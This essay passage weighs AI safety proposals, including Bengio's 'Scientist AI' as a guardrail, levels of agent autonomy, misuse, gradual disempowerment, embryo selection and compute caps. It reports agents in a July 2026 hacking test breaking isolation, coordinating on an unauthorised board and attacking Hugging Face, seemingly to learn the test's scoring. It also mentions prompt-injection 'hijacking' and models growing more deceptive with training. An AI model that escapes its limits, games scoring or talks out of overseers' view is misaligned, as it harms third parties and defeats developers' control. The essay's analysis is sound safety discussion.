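Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants the most capable systems to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design, called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Scientist AI could help researchers choose experiments, including ones on how to make AI safe.

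The Scientist AI could also check agents' proposed actions by estimating the probability of harm and blocking any action that exceeded a limit people had set. Suppose the benefits office allows at most a 1 per cent chance that an action wrongly leaves a family without rent money. If the estimates are accurate, 10,000 approved actions could still cause up to 100 such cases on average. The office would have to lower the limit as its agent did more.

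Even a system that only makes predictions can affect events, for example when an election forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the system what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. They also expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its training would have a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to that solution. They cite evidence that today's models, by contrast, become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computation.

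Bengio and colleagues offer a research plan whose main safety claims still need testing on a working system. They defend it with the precautionary principle. If an experiment could end in catastrophe and nobody can calculate the odds, people should look for a safer way to get the benefits. Delay also does harm, since some patients would die waiting for treatments that agents might have found sooner, but a Scientist AI that sped up medical research would reduce that harm.

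A user could also turn the system into an agent. A short program could query it for a skilled hacker's next step, carry out that step and repeat. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the system could withhold predictions that would influence the world in unethical ways. This works only while users can't remove the second copy.

### Levels of autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) would rule out only the most autonomous agents. They distinguish five levels of control, shown here with examples from the benefits office.

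| System | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own text | Drafts a letter |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends an appeal to the right team |
| Tool call | How to use the functions people have chosen | Searches the payslip records |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Works through an appeal to a decision |
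| Fully autonomous agent | The writing and running of new code | Writes its own program to reach records that staff never connected |

They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, because a mistake can spread through more steps and fewer people can stop it. They think semi-autonomous systems balance risk and benefit better.

Mitchell and colleagues drew their evidence from a review of products and earlier research, so it can't show how fast the risk rises from one level of autonomy to the next. There are also exceptions to this rise, such as Waymo's cars, which have a low injury rate on surface streets. But a Waymo car can't write itself a new program for another purpose, so its safety record is weak evidence about the level that Mitchell and colleagues want developers to avoid.

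Mitchell and her three co-authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR's brief independent investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

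The incident is strong evidence that agents can exceed the limits their developers intend, and that a leading developer may take a week to find out. If the system had needed a person's approval for each connection to another company, it could not have gone so far unless someone had approved the requests, perhaps without reading them.

METR concluded that the agents' attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring worked. The attack does not show that the agents wanted power or would have resisted being switched off. The agents were taking a hacking test, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often an agent that handles invoices would attack anyone. People could also have used the same models to attack Hugging Face on purpose.

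### How aids could make control harder

Augmentation can create a false sense of security, because supervising a machine can erode the skills that supervision requires. In their 2026 paper on oversight, Mitchell and colleagues credit the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge with identifying this "irony of automation" in 1983. If a government allowed a dangerous system only because a person had to approve its actions, and that person stopped paying attention, the approval rule would make people less safe.

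Good aids could also speed up the creation of dangerous agents, since AI researchers use them too. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that later agents could use tools that already plan well. It considers whether developers should therefore speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while they are still weak. That makes sense only if nobody can delay dangerous agents and people would learn enough from the early ones to control their successors.

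### Misuse

An aid strengthens whoever uses it. A model that helps a chemist plan a synthesis may also help a poisoner, even if it never acts on its own. When the user is a poisoner, the assistance gain measures danger. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon or spread misinformation are in effect tests of a person and an AI working together. Testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

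Making both attackers and defenders more capable can still increase the risk of a successful attack. Suppose a tool has 500 million users and one in a million wants to kill a large number of people. That is 500 people. If the tool raises each one's yearly chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year rises from about 0.5 per cent to about 5 per cent. Defenders have the tool too, and Drexler expects advanced services to help them detect attacks. Whether that is enough depends on the kind of attack. Programmers can repair software in hours, but developing a new vaccine takes much longer.

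Keeping AI to an advisory role offers some protection. Large crimes usually need accomplices, who may refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. Agents could replace those accomplices, whereas an advisory AI leaves much of the work to people. Agents also give criminals a new target. Mitchell and colleagues' 2025 paper describes "hijacking", in which an outsider instructs someone else's agent to send out confidential information. A drafting aid that read the same instruction in a claimant's letter could put it in a draft, but it couldn't send the files.

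For dangerous knowledge, then, what the AI will explain and to whom matters more than whether it acts. A developer can refuse some requests, check users' identities, or limit the most capable version to researchers it trusts. Each of these measures also makes the AI less useful to honest people, and the last gives more power to whoever decides which researchers to trust.

### Gradual disempowerment

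People could also lose control without any crime, accident or AI disobeying its instructions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Ideas and customs survive because people choose to pass them on. If AI can take over these roles, an institution can neglect people and still prosper, and it may do better than rivals that keep spending money on people.

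This extends Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power from wages to society as a whole. One of the paper's comparisons is with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxing citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence governments, which could then weaken the laws that protect people without jobs.

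Augmentation slows this process because people are still needed. If the city secretly decided to reject valid appeals to save money, it would need its caseworkers to carry out the order. Some might refuse or talk to a newspaper, whereas an agent would refuse only if its developers had trained it to.

But people can lose influence even while they make every decision. If the aid lets ten caseworkers do the work of a hundred, the city has fewer people who could object. Those ten may also come to follow the aid's advice without much thought. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues of real conversations with Claude. The study found that in some conversations, users' beliefs, values or actions moved further from reality. Users rated those conversations favourably, so satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the problem.

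Drexler had already said he expected senior people to keep their authority over the most important decisions, because they would gain little by giving it up. Long-term strategy rarely requires an instant answer, and a leader who is short of time can choose quickly from a list of good options. His expectation is plausible for presidents and chief executives, but caseworkers, whose influence comes from being needed, could lose theirs. A government in which only the leader still had influence would be very bad for everyone else.

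Another objection is that institutions already look after many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners vote and own property, and governments take care not to offend them. One reply is that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that votes and property protect people only while those with power respect the law. Neither side has a close precedent, since there has never been a country where nearly everyone's work was unnecessary.

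Some critics expect AI itself to solve the problem. If everyone had a capable, faithful AI, it could warn them that they were losing influence and bargain on their behalf. In a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complained that such replies often shift the difficulty elsewhere. People who work on making AI obedient leave the rest to government, while people who work on government expect obedient AI to help. Such advisers would help, but people would need to have them before losing the power to insist on them.

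### Smarter people first?

MIRI, the institute that Karnofsky criticised, now favours making people more intelligent before anyone builds superhuman AI. This would mean changing people biologically, whereas Engelbart wanted to give them better tools and methods. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), MIRI's co-founder Yudkowsky was less hopeful about improving the human brain. He thought it would be easier to build an airliner than to enlarge a living bird to the same size, and for a similar reason he expected AI to overtake such improvements.

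More intelligent people might also build dangerous AI sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in *Superintelligence* (2014) that enhancement would probably still help. Engineers can make AI more capable by trial and error, but they may have only one chance to make a superhuman system safe. Safety would then depend more on foresight, which greater intelligence should improve. This assumes that the people with the most foresight would be in charge, or that those in charge would listen to them.

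In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI and suggest that more intelligent people might eventually learn to build it safely. The plan depends on the halt because enhancing people is slow. A child born in 2028 from an embryo chosen for intelligence would not turn 25 until 2053.

Choosing embryos would also have a small effect at first. Bostrom and Carl Shulman estimated in 2014 that picking the best of ten could add about 11.5 IQ points. The best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and they took the relevant genetic differences between siblings to have a standard deviation of 7.5 points:

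expected gain = 1.54 × 7.5 × accuracy of the genetic test

Their figure corresponds to an accuracy of 1. With an accuracy of 0.2, the gain is about 2.3 points. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the tests available then would yield about 2.5 points. Better tests would raise the gain, but one generation of selection would still produce people well within the present human range.

Fairness is another problem. The Guardian reported in 2024 that an American start-up was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos. If only rich parents could pay, enhancement might concentrate power in a few families. The children would also grow up with a task that other people chose for them. Better tools for today's safety researchers avoid both problems and could help within months. But they can't provide the extra decades that Yudkowsky and Soares think people need.

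### Would augmentation survive competition?

Companies already have commercial reasons to prefer automation, and competition could make it hard for any one of them to hold back. Suppose two companies can each sell aids or agents. The table gives the first company's gain, and the second company's gains work the same way. The gain is low when both sell agents because both suffer from the accidents and the loss of public trust.

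| The first company's choice | The other sells aids | The other sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sell aids | 10 | 4 |
| Sell agents | 14 | 7 |
| Sell agents and pay a fine of 5 | 9 | 2 |

Without a fine, each company does better by selling agents, whatever the other does, so both end up with 7 when they could have had 10. With the fine, each does better by selling aids. The argument depends on the invented figures. If Drexler is right that bounded services can do everything customers want, companies would have little reason to build the most dangerous agents. Companies will build those agents if Gwern is right, unless someone prevents it.

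Karnofsky had also considered a race for power. He argued that a programmer greedy enough to release an untested agent would ignore any theory about how to make it safe, so the right response was security measures that stop people from launching such agents. Even the best-known proposal for tools therefore depended partly on enforcement.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, describes what such limits could look like. He is most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive, and AlphaFold is very good at one scientific problem but pursues no goals of its own. Aguirre would allow powerful tools like these but would stop developers from combining all three properties until they know how to control the result.

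He proposes that companies report how much computation they use, and that governments cap it at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would also have to pay for any harm, even if nobody could prove they had been careless.

Autonomy is hard to regulate directly because a short program can turn an aid into an agent, as it did at the benefits office, and an inspector might never see that program. A cap on computation avoids this difficulty, since large numbers of advanced chips are much harder to hide and few companies can make them. But the cap would weaken as methods improved. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after four years a developer could do with the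 same computation what would have taken 64 times as much at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each would need some way to check that its rivals were doing the same.

Capping computation would also restrict some systems that people want to keep. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, so a limit that held back a dangerous agent might also make the Scientist AI used as its guardrail less reliable. Regulators could exempt systems that don't act, but they would then have to judge how easily someone could turn each one into an agent.

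Aguirre's limits might not preserve augmentation in ordinary work. An agent that can only decide housing appeals is autonomous but not general, so the benefits office could probably keep using it. The city would have to decide separately to keep the caseworker, for reasons such as accountability or the claimant's wish to be heard.
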